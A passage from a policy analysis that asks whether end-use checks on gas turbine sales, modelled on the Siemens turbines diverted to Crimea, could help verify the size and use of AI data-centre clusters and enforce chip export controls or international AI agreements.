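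Small turbines are less efficient, but a developer can install them sooner and add more as the cluster grows. Some come mounted on trailers, including versions of the Titan 130 and GE Vernova's jet-derived TM2500. A trailer-mounted turbine needs much less preparation than the 189-tonne machines in Crimea, and its owner can later tow it to another customer. That makes it useful to rental companies, but it also makes it hard to predict from the turbine's first site where it will be in two years.

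### Order backlogs and delivery times

Buyers ordered 38 GW of gas turbines in one quarter of 2026, 71% more than a year earlier, according to *Rekordquartal!: Gasturbinen-Boom bei Siemens Energy* (2026). The article also reports that Siemens Energy is in the lead and that delivery times are rising sharply.

Martucci's *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (2026) reports that the company had reached that backlog in July and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031. The company's chief executive described an increasingly diverse group of customers that includes data centres, so not all of the backlog is for AI. By November the company's total order book, which covers more than turbines, had reached $197 billion. ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026) names data centres as the main source of the growth.

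The wait for Doosan's turbines has grown quickly. The company signed its first American order in October 2025 and held a shipping ceremony for a finished turbine less than 12 months later. In March 2026 it sold seven more to an undisclosed American company for data centres, with delivery at one a month from May 2029. The first of these is due more than three years after the sale, although the buyer's own building schedule may explain part of the wait.

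The shortage has led at least one customer to start making parts. SpaceX is moving into production of core gas turbine components to secure power for its data centres, according to Edaily's *스페이스X까지 가스터빈 부품 진출* (2026). A buyer that can make its own parts depends less on the original maker, as Siemens learned when Russian companies replaced the equipment it had withheld.

Turbine makers are in a much stronger position than Siemens was in 2016. Siemens Energy nearly doubled its free cash flow before tax to €8.8 billion in the 2026 financial year, according to Windkraft-Journal's *Alle Finanzziele erreicht* (2026). Customers wait years for turbines, so a maker that turned away a doubtful buyer could probably sell the turbine to someone else. But the wait also makes each turbine more valuable to anyone willing to resell it.

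### How the Crimean plants compare with a large cluster

The four diverted turbines went into two plants with a combined capacity of 940 MW. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that Colossus 2 has 946 MW of IT power, the capacity needed for its computing hardware. Colossus 2 was the largest operating AI data centre on Epoch's list in September 2026, but by the November update the New Carlisle site that Amazon runs for Anthropic had overtaken it with 1,037 MW.

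The Crimean plants could not run all of Colossus 2, although the two figures look almost equal, because IT power leaves out cooling and other loads. To include these, Epoch normally multiplies IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and by 1.4 for others. At 1.4, Colossus 2 would need about 1,320 MW at its peak. The Crimean plants could supply about 70% of that, with no spare unit to cover repairs.

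The higher figure is consistent with the generating capacity for Colossus 2, which Cleanview put at about 1.3 GW in May 2026, when the site had no utility power. The comparison is rough because the two estimates are six months apart and Epoch expects its IT power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value only about 80% of the time. For Colossus 2, that gives a range of roughly 680 to 1,320 MW.

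Cleanview's figures also allow a rough conversion from generating capacity to chips. Colossus 2 has about 550,000 of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, or one for every 2.4 kW of generating capacity. At that ratio, the two Crimean plants could power about 400,000 of these chips. Even one of the four gas turbines, without its steam turbine, could support about 114 MW of IT power, above the 100 MW threshold at which Epoch starts tracking a data centre.

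### Doosan's turbines for xAI

On 13 October 2025 Doosan announced that it had sold two 380 MW turbines to a "major American" technology company for a data centre, as Asia Business Daily's *Doosan Enerbility Makes First Gas Turbine Export* reported. Doosan did not name the buyer. On 17 December it announced an order for three more for data centres the same company was building, according to Asia Business Daily's *Doosan Enerbility Secures Additional Order for Three Gas Turbines*.

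In January 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis posted on X that xAI had bought five Doosan turbines, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied "True", according to The Korea Times' *Doosan chair heads to US*. Asia Business Daily's *Musk Personally Confirms* links his reply to the two earlier contracts.

Doosan knew who its customer was when it signed, and it knew from the first contract that the turbines were for data centres. It did not name the customer publicly, which is common in this business and no sign of anything improper. It has also not named the buyer of the seven turbines ordered in March 2026.

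Doosan openly named SpaceXAI as its customer when a turbine left the factory in Changwon on 6 October 2026. People from SpaceXAI attended the ceremony as the ordering party, according to *두산에너빌, 美 스페이스XAI에 가스터빈 수출…출하식 개최* (Ko, 2026). Doosan said only that the turbine was for an energy infrastructure project in the United States. It must have known more, since a turbine of this size needs a plant designed around it. Cleanview lists the five turbines among the equipment on order for Colossus 2.

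Since the first contract, xAI had become part of SpaceX and taken the name SpaceXAI, as the Democratic congressman Pallone (2026) noted in a letter to Musk that July. Anthropic had also become a major customer of the Colossus sites. Doosan could not have learned about the Anthropic deal by questioning xAI in October 2025, because xAI signed it seven months later.

### Rented turbines at Southaven

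The trailer-mounted turbines that power Colossus 2 have a longer chain of companies between maker and user. Solar Turbines and GE Vernova built many of them. xAI rents mainly from Solaris Energy Infrastructure, which had committed about 1,140 MW, or 67% of its order book, to xAI. If Solaris ordered turbines before finding a customer for them, the makers could have known only that they were selling to a rental company.

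xAI's Colossus 2 cluster is in Tennessee, but its gas turbines are in Mississippi. In mid-2025 xAI bought a former Duke Energy power plant in Southaven, just across the state line from Memphis, and, according to SemiAnalysis, ran power lines from there to the cluster. A turbine maker that checked the delivery address would have found an old power station, where gas turbines are normal.

The civil rights organisation NAACP addressed its *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026) to X.AI Corp and a second company involved at the plant, MZX Tech LLC. The two share an address in Palo Alto. American companies often use a separate legal entity for each project, so this is no reason for suspicion. But as the two Technopromexport companies showed, a turbine maker with a promise from one company would need to know whether that promise also bound the other.

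Outsiders also struggled to count the turbines. When the NAACP and two environmental groups sued in April 2026, they believed the site had 33. The state regulator then confirmed 46, and Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images taken in mid-May. xAI was still adding turbines that spring, so all three counts could have been right when they were made.

On 30 April 2026 SpaceX agreed to buy about $2 billion worth of mobile turbines. In the first quarter it had also agreed to buy $925 million worth for delivery through 2029. The Decoder gives a total of $2.8 billion, slightly less than these two purchases combined. Gizmodo reports that SpaceX's stock market filing did not identify the sellers. If the $2 billion covers turbines that xAI was already renting, their ownership would change while they stayed in place.

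### Boom's turbines for Crusoe

The third purchase is the most open of the three. Boom Supersonic, which is developing a supersonic airliner, has designed a 42 MW power turbine derived from its aircraft engine. Its first big customer is Crusoe, which builds data centres for AI. In February 2026 Baker Hughes (2026) announced that it would supply 25 generators for Boom's turbines, and said they were for Crusoe's AI data centres. So even the supplier of a component knew who the buyer was and what the turbines were for.

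Boom has committed 1.21 GW to Crusoe, but 25 turbines of 42 MW each come to only 1.05 GW. There may be a second generator order, or the companies may be using the generators' rating instead of the turbines'. Nobody has suggested anything is wrong with this deal, which suggests that a mismatch between an order and a project can be innocent.

| | Doosan's five turbines | Mobile turbines at Southaven | Boom's turbines |
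| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer | xAI | xAI, renting mainly from Solaris | Crusoe |
| Owner | SpaceX, through xAI, once delivered | Solaris for the units it rents out; SpaceX for any it has bought | Probably Crusoe |
| Operator of the power plant | Probably xAI or a subsidiary | xAI and MZX Tech, according to the NAACP | Probably Crusoe |
| AI company using the power | SpaceXAI, possibly Anthropic | SpaceXAI and Anthropic | Crusoe's customers |
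| What the maker knew at signing | The buyer and the data-centre use | Perhaps only the rental company | The buyer and the AI use |

### What the law asks of sellers

Export law covers only some of these sales. Doosan ships its turbines from South Korea, but Solar Turbines, GE Vernova and Boom are American companies selling to American customers. Export offices have no reason to review a turbine that never leaves the country.

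For exported turbines, the EU rules that came out of the Crimean case and the war in Ukraine depend mostly on the destination, the recipient and the type of goods. Exporters of jet-derived turbines have more reason than most to check the EU's dual-use list, which includes some aircraft and marine turbines.

Neither those EU rules nor the American guidance on red flags requires a seller to verify whether a turbine will serve an AI cluster, and a data centre buying a generator would hardly count as a red flag. In the Taman case, Siemens had a legal reason to care where its turbines went because Crimea was a prohibited destination. These rules give a maker selling to an AI company in a permitted country no similar reason to ask whose models the electricity will run.

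In practice, air-pollution law has produced more information about turbines at AI clusters. The permit that Mississippi issued for Southaven in March 2026 covers 41 permanent units and lists their models, which an inspector would want to know: 17 Titan 130s, 16 Titan 350s and eight 50 MW machines from ProEnergy. But the state exempts trailer-mounted turbines from permits for up to a year, so the turbines that are easiest to move came with the least paperwork. The Southern Environmental Law Center disputes the state's reading of the law.

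### Why a government might want to know

One reason to check the end use of gas turbines is to enforce export controls on AI chips. The United States restricts exports of its most advanced chips, above all to China, and smuggled chips still need electricity. A large turbine order for a data centre whose owner can't legally buy such chips would give investigators a lead.

End-use checks on turbines would work only for big clusters. At the Colossus 2 ratio, a single Titan 130 can run about 7,000 chips and a 380 MW Doosan turbine about 160,000. A smuggler with a few thousand chips needs less than 20 MW, which an ordinary grid connection might supply. Checks on the chips themselves would be more useful in that case.

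The case for checking turbines is stronger under an international agreement that limits the size of AI clusters. Inspectors would have to find the large sites and check each one's size against its owner's declaration. A gigawatt of generating capacity is hard to hide, and buyers have to order it early. Doosan already has orders for seven turbines for delivery to data centres in 2029, and the customer has probably not yet bought the chips they will power.

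Turbine records could also narrow outsiders' estimates of a cluster's power. Epoch works from satellite images, permits and company statements, and sometimes has to infer a site's power from its cooling equipment. A turbine maker knows the exact rating of each unit it has delivered. For a cluster with no other source of power, the sum of these ratings would be an upper limit, though backup turbines would make it too high. The sum would be too low for a cluster that also uses grid power, such as Colossus 1, where turbines provide only about 200 of the 500 MW.

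Knowing the place and the capacity would still not show who uses the chips or for what purpose. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user. Either company can end their agreement with 90 days' notice, and another customer could take over the same chips over the internet. The chips can also switch between training a new model and running one that answers questions from the public. At Taman, the buyer had to put four heavy machines on a barge to break its promise, but an AI company could break a promise about users or training without moving any equipment or changing how the turbines run.

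## Applying the Crimean checks to a turbine for an AI cluster

The Taman contract mainly restricted where the turbines could go. A seller concerned about AI clusters may also need to restrict who uses a turbine and what its electricity is used for, which is much harder to check.

### Place, user and purpose

| Condition | In the Taman contract | For an AI cluster | What a check must establish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
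| Place | Only in the Krasnodar region, not in Crimea | Only at the declared site | Where the turbine stands |
| User | No transfer to others without consent | Not for a company barred from buying advanced chips | Who owns the plant and who takes its power |
| Purpose | Not to supply the Crimean grid | Not for an undeclared AI cluster | What the electricity runs |

Location is the easiest of these to check, because a large turbine stands in one place and an engineer on site can confirm where it is.

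A turbine can change owners without being moved. When OAO Technopromexport agreed to resell the turbines in October 2015, a visitor to SGTT's factory would have seen no sign of the deal.

The promise about the Crimean grid came closest to a condition on what the turbines could be used for, and it shows why such a condition is hard to check. Power from many stations mixes in the same lines. A meter at the plant records how much electricity leaves but not who uses it, and a data centre 200 kilometres away can buy the output under a contract that the turbine maker never sees. A private line is easier to check because an inspector can follow it from the plant to the building it supplies.

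American controls on AI chips had a similar problem. In 2009 BIS, the US export-control agency, concluded that its rules did not cover computing power provided over a network, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company that could not import advanced chips could therefore generally rent them in another country. By February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) was describing remote access as a "path of least resistance" around the controls.

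BIS narrowed this gap in November 2026. The new rule requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide significant computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries, or to companies with owners there. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing speed. About 760 Nvidia H100 chips reach it. Scher and Thiergart estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, so 760 would need only about 1 MW.

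A check on turbine sales could not enforce a limit that low, because even a Titan 130, one of the smaller turbines sold to AI companies, produces 16.5 MW.

### An invented example: power for an aluminium smelter

In a hypothetical order, a company buys four 235 MW combined-cycle units, 940 MW in all, and declares that they will power a new aluminium smelter. A hypothetical international agreement requires owners to declare large AI clusters, and the sale contract forbids powering an undeclared one. The buyer installs all four units at the agreed address, then uses the electricity for a data centre.

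A smelter makes a good cover story because it uses a lot of power day and night. Making a tonne of aluminium takes roughly 14 MWh, so a smelter producing 500,000 tonnes a year needs about 800 MW.

The seller first compares the size of the order with the power the project needs. This check would have worked well at Taman, because the Russian government had published the size of the plant and the buyer could not change it. Here the buyer chooses both the order and the project it declares. An order for 940 MW looks reasonable for an 800 MW smelter, and even a little small, since the plant could supply only 705 MW with one unit out of service. The check would catch only a careless buyer, such as one that ordered 940 MW for a 250,000-tonne smelter needing 400 MW.

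Proof of the site is much more useful. A smelter of this size needs about a million tonnes of alumina a year, so it needs a supply contract and a port or railway. It also needs long halls for the smelting cells. Before dispatch, the seller can ask for the contracts and permits and send an engineer to inspect the construction. Data halls look different, mainly because of their cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a review of ways to enforce AI agreements, concludes that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 MW for this reason.

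The buyer could make this harder with a better cover story, such as a cryptocurrency mine, which also consists of halls full of computers with heavy cooling and a steady load. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 such mines with an estimated total of 10,275 MW, the largest up to 500 MW. An inspector would have to look inside the racks to tell a mine from an AI cluster. The buyer could also build a real smelter at half the declared size and put data halls next door.

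A ban on resale without consent does nothing in this example, because the buyer keeps the turbines and sells or uses the electricity. To help, the clause would have to cover sales of power, leases of the site and a takeover of the buyer, and it would still depend on the buyer to report them.

Controlled delivery, the rule Siemens adopted in 2017, would also fail to detect the deception. Siemens's staff would escort the turbines to the right site and set them on their foundations. They might notice that the building across the road was not a smelter, but only if somebody had asked them to look and report it.

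Repeat inspections would show whether the turbines were still at the plant, and whether the buyer had since built data halls there or replaced the smelter with a cluster. But if the buyer sent the power through the grid to a distant data centre, an inspector at the plant would find four turbines running normally and, at most, a smelter that was idle or too small to use their output.

| Check | Would catch | Would miss | Main cost |
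| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matching capacity to the project | An order too large for the declared smelter | A smelter sized on paper to fit the order | A few hours of an engineer's time |
| Proof of site and permits | A missing smelter, or data halls already under construction | Halls built later or elsewhere on the grid | Several days' work and a visit |
| Ban on resale without consent | A sale that the buyer reports or that becomes public | Sale of the electricity instead of the turbines | Little to write, a lot to enforce |
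| Controlled delivery | Delivery to another site | Misuse at the right site | Storage and interest if the site is late |
| Repeat inspection | Missing turbines, and data halls near the plant | A distant data centre, and remote users of a declared one | Probably tens of thousands of euros a visit |

The costs are rough estimates, since Siemens gave no figures in the announcement that Kyiv Post reproduced. The cost of controlled delivery is the easiest to estimate. Four turbines were worth about €112 million at the 2015 price, so at 6% interest a seller would pay about €560,000 for each month it had to hold them.

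A delay could cost the buyer far more, given that Anthropic pays xAI $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity. A maker that wants AI companies to accept site checks therefore has to do them during foundation work, so that the checks don't delay honest customers.

### What carries over from Crimea

The most useful lesson is that a seller has the most power over a buyer before it hands over the turbine, whatever condition it wants to enforce. At Taman, an inspector could have found an empty site before the handover. In the smelter example, a visit at the same stage would reveal that there were no alumina silos, or that there were rows of chillers. If the seller discovers this a year later, it can still complain, sue or withhold service, but the turbine will already be powering the cluster.

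A signature also remains weak evidence. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which lists warning signs for companies that sell AI chips, still relies heavily on signed certificates, but it goes further than Siemens did in 2016. BIS recommends visiting the data centre or using an independent auditor to confirm what the customer has written, and advises extra scrutiny of data centres of 10 MW or more.

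Several of the questions BIS suggests would have been awkward for Technopromexport. One is whether the customer will use the goods itself, keep them in stock or resell them, and to whom it would resell them. By the handover in August 2016, OAO Technopromexport would have had to lie or name the company building the Crimean plants. BIS also advises sellers to check when a customer was founded, because smugglers often set up new companies after a ban. OOO Technopromexport was founded in May 2014, less than two months after the annexation.

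One of the warning signs is a data centre that cannot confirm it has enough power and cooling for the chips. The chip seller therefore needs to know where the electricity will come from, while the turbine seller needs to know what it will run. A government that collected both answers could compare them. If the data centre in the example named the four turbines as its power supply, the comparison would expose the false story about the smelter. This would not work for smuggled chips, because the supplier doesn't know their real location.

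For an AI cluster, a turbine's location is not enough to show whether the buyer has kept its promise. In 2017, moving the turbines to Crimea broke the contract, and a photograph of them on a quay was strong evidence of that. In the smelter example, the turbines never leave the agreed site. Setting a turbine on its foundation was the strongest part of Siemens's new rule, but here it proves only that the buyer kept its promise about location, which it meant to keep.

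A contract is also weaker when the user can change without a sale. The promise at Taman bound the company that signed it. Morrison Foerster explains that the November 2026 chip rule covers later transfers and changes of use, even by someone who took no part in the original export. A turbine maker can use a contract to require its customer to pass the conditions on, but only a law would bind a later owner who had never agreed to them.

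Unless governments introduce a rule about power for AI clusters, a turbine maker would also be asking about users and purposes voluntarily, and mostly for the benefit of others.

### Ordinary customers and full order books

Almost all the AI companies buying turbines today are acting lawfully, so a maker should not treat AI use as a warning sign in itself. The smelter buyer's offence is falsely declaring that the turbine is for a smelter. A company with a lawful cluster may want to keep its plans from competitors, but it has no good reason to tell its turbine supplier that it is making aluminium.

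Even a fairly accurate check would flag mostly honest customers. Suppose that the customers behind five out of 350 large data-centre projects were hiding something, and that a check caught all five but also raised doubts about 5% of the others. The turbine makers would then suspect about 17 honest customers as well as the five dishonest ones. They should therefore ask more questions before refusing a customer whose check raises doubts.

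A maker with a full order book loses less by refusing a sale, but it also faces two problems that Siemens did not have. First, a buyer may wait three years or more for delivery, and its plans may change for legitimate reasons in that time, so the maker needs to check the buyer's original answers again before dispatch. Second, a place in the queue is valuable, and a resale ban that covered only finished turbines would let a buyer sell its place to someone the maker had never examined.

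A contractual penalty may not deter an AI company. The Institute for Progress's *Special Compute Zones* notes that computing hardware costs vastly more than the electricity to run it. A penalty equal to the 2015 price of all four turbines would equal about three days of Anthropic's payments for its capacity near Memphis. Losing access to future turbines, parts and service would probably worry a buyer more.

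Nvidia used that kind of pressure on Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore suspected of sending Nvidia chips to China. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a US Senate committee in December 2026 that the company had met resistance when it tried to examine equipment it had supplied, some of it still in boxes. The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026) reports that Nvidia's general counsel put Megaspeed on a no-ship list in June 2025, after this resistance. This is Huang's own account, given while senators were looking into whether he knew of diversion. If it is accurate, Nvidia cut off Megaspeed for resisting inspection, without waiting for proof that the chips had gone to China.

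A turbine maker could do the same with service. Large turbines need skilled maintenance for decades, and the engineers who visit to do it could also check the site at little extra cost. Technopromexport managed without Siemens, but it had state backing and could draw on other Siemens machines in Russia. A private data-centre company would find it harder to manage without the turbine maker.

### Trailers

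Most of the Crimean checks fail for small mobile turbines, because the maker's staff have no large foundation to inspect and the buyer can move the turbines off the site afterwards. A buyer could match the 940 MW in the example with 57 Titan 130s on trailers.

The buyer could also divide the order so that ten companies each rented five or six turbines, and each order would look too small to matter. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, treats server equipment orders split between companies as a sign of a hidden AI site, to be considered alongside building permits and requests for grid connections. The same approach could work for turbines, but only for someone who could see the orders placed with several makers and rental companies.

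A location tracker would help more than controlled delivery. Satellite positioning works poorly for AI chips because data centre walls block the signals and because it is easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A trailer-mounted turbine stands outdoors, so its tracker could receive the signals, but its location could still be faked. Somebody also has to know where each turbine should be. For chips, CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), a report from a Georgetown University research centre, recommends making a single body responsible for this, even when a chip changes hands several times. A register of mobile turbines by serial number could follow the same model, though it would not show who was using the electricity.

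### Turbine records in an AI agreement

Researchers have proposed using power equipment to check compliance with international limits on AI, though mostly as one source of evidence among many. Scher and Thiergart suggest watching electricity grids and off-grid generators for signs of large data centres. Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, come closer to a turbine check by proposing to use the public statements and private documents of companies that supply data centres, because these sites need many specialised components besides chips.

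In the smelter example, such a record would show the buyer's purchase of 940 MW of generating capacity, its expected arrival date and its stated use. Inspectors could then compare the record with satellite pictures. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends using imagery to complement other verification methods.

Turbine records are useful for finding a data centre of several hundred megawatts even if satellites can already find any above 10 MW, mainly because the records are available earlier. A buyer may order large turbines three years before delivery, while satellites can detect a site only once work has begun. The records also give inspectors a reason to look again at a site that a satellite analyst might have labelled a factory.

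An agreement could also give inspectors rights that a seller doesn't have. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty under which a country must open a suspected site within 24 hours of a demand. Inspectors could watch the site in the meantime and search vehicles leaving it. The draft also protects suppliers who report violations and cancels any confidentiality agreement that would stop them. A turbine engineer who noticed that the smelter was full of computers could report it without being sued by the customer.

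Short notice matters for this kind of inspection. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises an American bill for requiring only "periodic" audits of chips, because a company that knows the date can move the evidence beforehand. Nobody could move four large turbines or a row of data halls in a day, but the operator could stop a forbidden training run within minutes. An inspection at 24 hours' notice is therefore better at finding an undeclared cluster than at showing what a declared one was doing.

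State-backed buyers remain the hardest case, as they were in Crimea. A government can shut out a private seller's inspectors, protect the buyer in its own courts and order its grid operator to keep quiet. It may not need to buy turbines at all. Scher and Thiergart note that reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, enough for 100,000 H100s. The draft treaty's executive council must also approve each inspection by consensus, so a suspected state with a seat on the council might be able to block an inspection of itself.

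### The objection that one case proves little

The Crimean case cannot show how often buyers divert equipment or how often checks prevent it. It is famous because the checks failed, and few people would have heard of it if a site visit had stopped the sale in 2016.

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered more than ten chip-smuggling schemes, and cites an estimate that over 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Jacob Feldgoise, a CSET researcher whom Tavenner interviewed, explained that a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and that each sale is an opportunity for smuggling. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses trade and company records to trace likely routes into China, including purchases by universities and shipments through South-East Asia.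 Diversion through resale, as between the two Technopromexport companies, therefore also happens outside Russian state business.

These cases have the same bias, though, because investigators know only about detected schemes. They are good evidence that intermediaries help buyers evade controls, but they do not reliably show what share of evasion any particular check would catch.

Some of the lessons don't depend on the number of cases. A dishonest buyer will sign a promise as readily as an honest one, and a grid hides who uses a turbine's power. We need more evidence on how well the checks work, such as how many dishonest buyers a site visit would deter and how many would prepare a more convincing site instead.

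### The objection that makers are poor investigators

A turbine maker profits from the sales it is supposed to check, and its engineers are not trained investigators. Siemens missed or ignored signs of the diversion that journalists found in public tenders.

Nvidia's experience also supports this objection. US Commerce Department investigators began looking at Megaspeed in 2024, the year before Nvidia stopped supplying it, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Huang could not tell the senators whether Nvidia had reported its concerns to the Commerce Department at the time. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation, although Public Trust Tracker says the department has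 not confirmed one and there are no public charges.

The objection is a good reason not to let makers decide whether a customer is honest, but a weaker reason to ignore what they know. A maker can report the buyer, the rated capacity, the site and the declared use without investigating anything. An official who received these reports from all the makers could notice a split order or a smelter with no building permit. CSET reached a similar conclusion about chips, recommending that a certified third party run the system that checks chips' locations, to avoid conflicts of interest.

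Makers would still have to visit the site before shipping the turbine, or pay an independent auditor to do so, because only the maker can hold the turbine back.

### The objection that chips are better to track

For most purposes, chips are better to track than turbines, because an AI cluster needs chips wherever its electricity comes from and a few companies control essential steps in making them. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, which would work in principle for a cluster of any size. Looking for hidden sites gets much harder below about 10,000 H100s, or 10 MW.

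Tracking may also be cheap. In one method, a trusted server sends a signal to a chip and times the reply to calculate the farthest away the chip could be. Research cited by Transformer suggests the necessary software update might cost less than $1 million. CSET describes the cost of a full system as "feasible but non-trivial". Its researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than these signals did.

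An inspector would have far fewer objects to find when checking turbines than when checking chips, which are small and spread by the thousands over many sites. By visiting four turbines, the inspector could check the power supply of hundreds of thousands of chips.

Chip tracking is also not yet in place. The US Chip Security Act would require some way of verifying where exported chips are, and in November 2026 Congress was considering including it in the annual defence bill. The chip industry's trade association called the requirements "potentially infeasible", but Nvidia representatives privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the Act, that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Even if the Act passes, inspectors will have to find chips that smugglers have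 already moved.

Knowing who owns a chip does not always show where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner, but the data centres it had identified housed only 15% of the total. Turbine records could help locate some of the rest, at least those in large clusters that generate their own power.

### The objection that power use is better to track

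Electricity records show a site's actual consumption rather than just the generating capacity it has bought. But Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a data centre's steady load looks much like that of a factory that runs day and night. The records would therefore also fail to expose a false claim that the turbines are for a smelter. And a cluster with its own turbines may have no utility bill to examine. For those sites, the turbine maker's delivery records and the gas supplier's sales records may be the best substitutes.

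Any check based on electrical power will become less useful as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart estimate that computing per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year. If that continued for five years, matching the computing power of a cluster that needs 940 MW today would take about 90 MW. Six trailer-mounted turbines could supply that, or an ordinary grid connection could, leaving no turbine sale to check.
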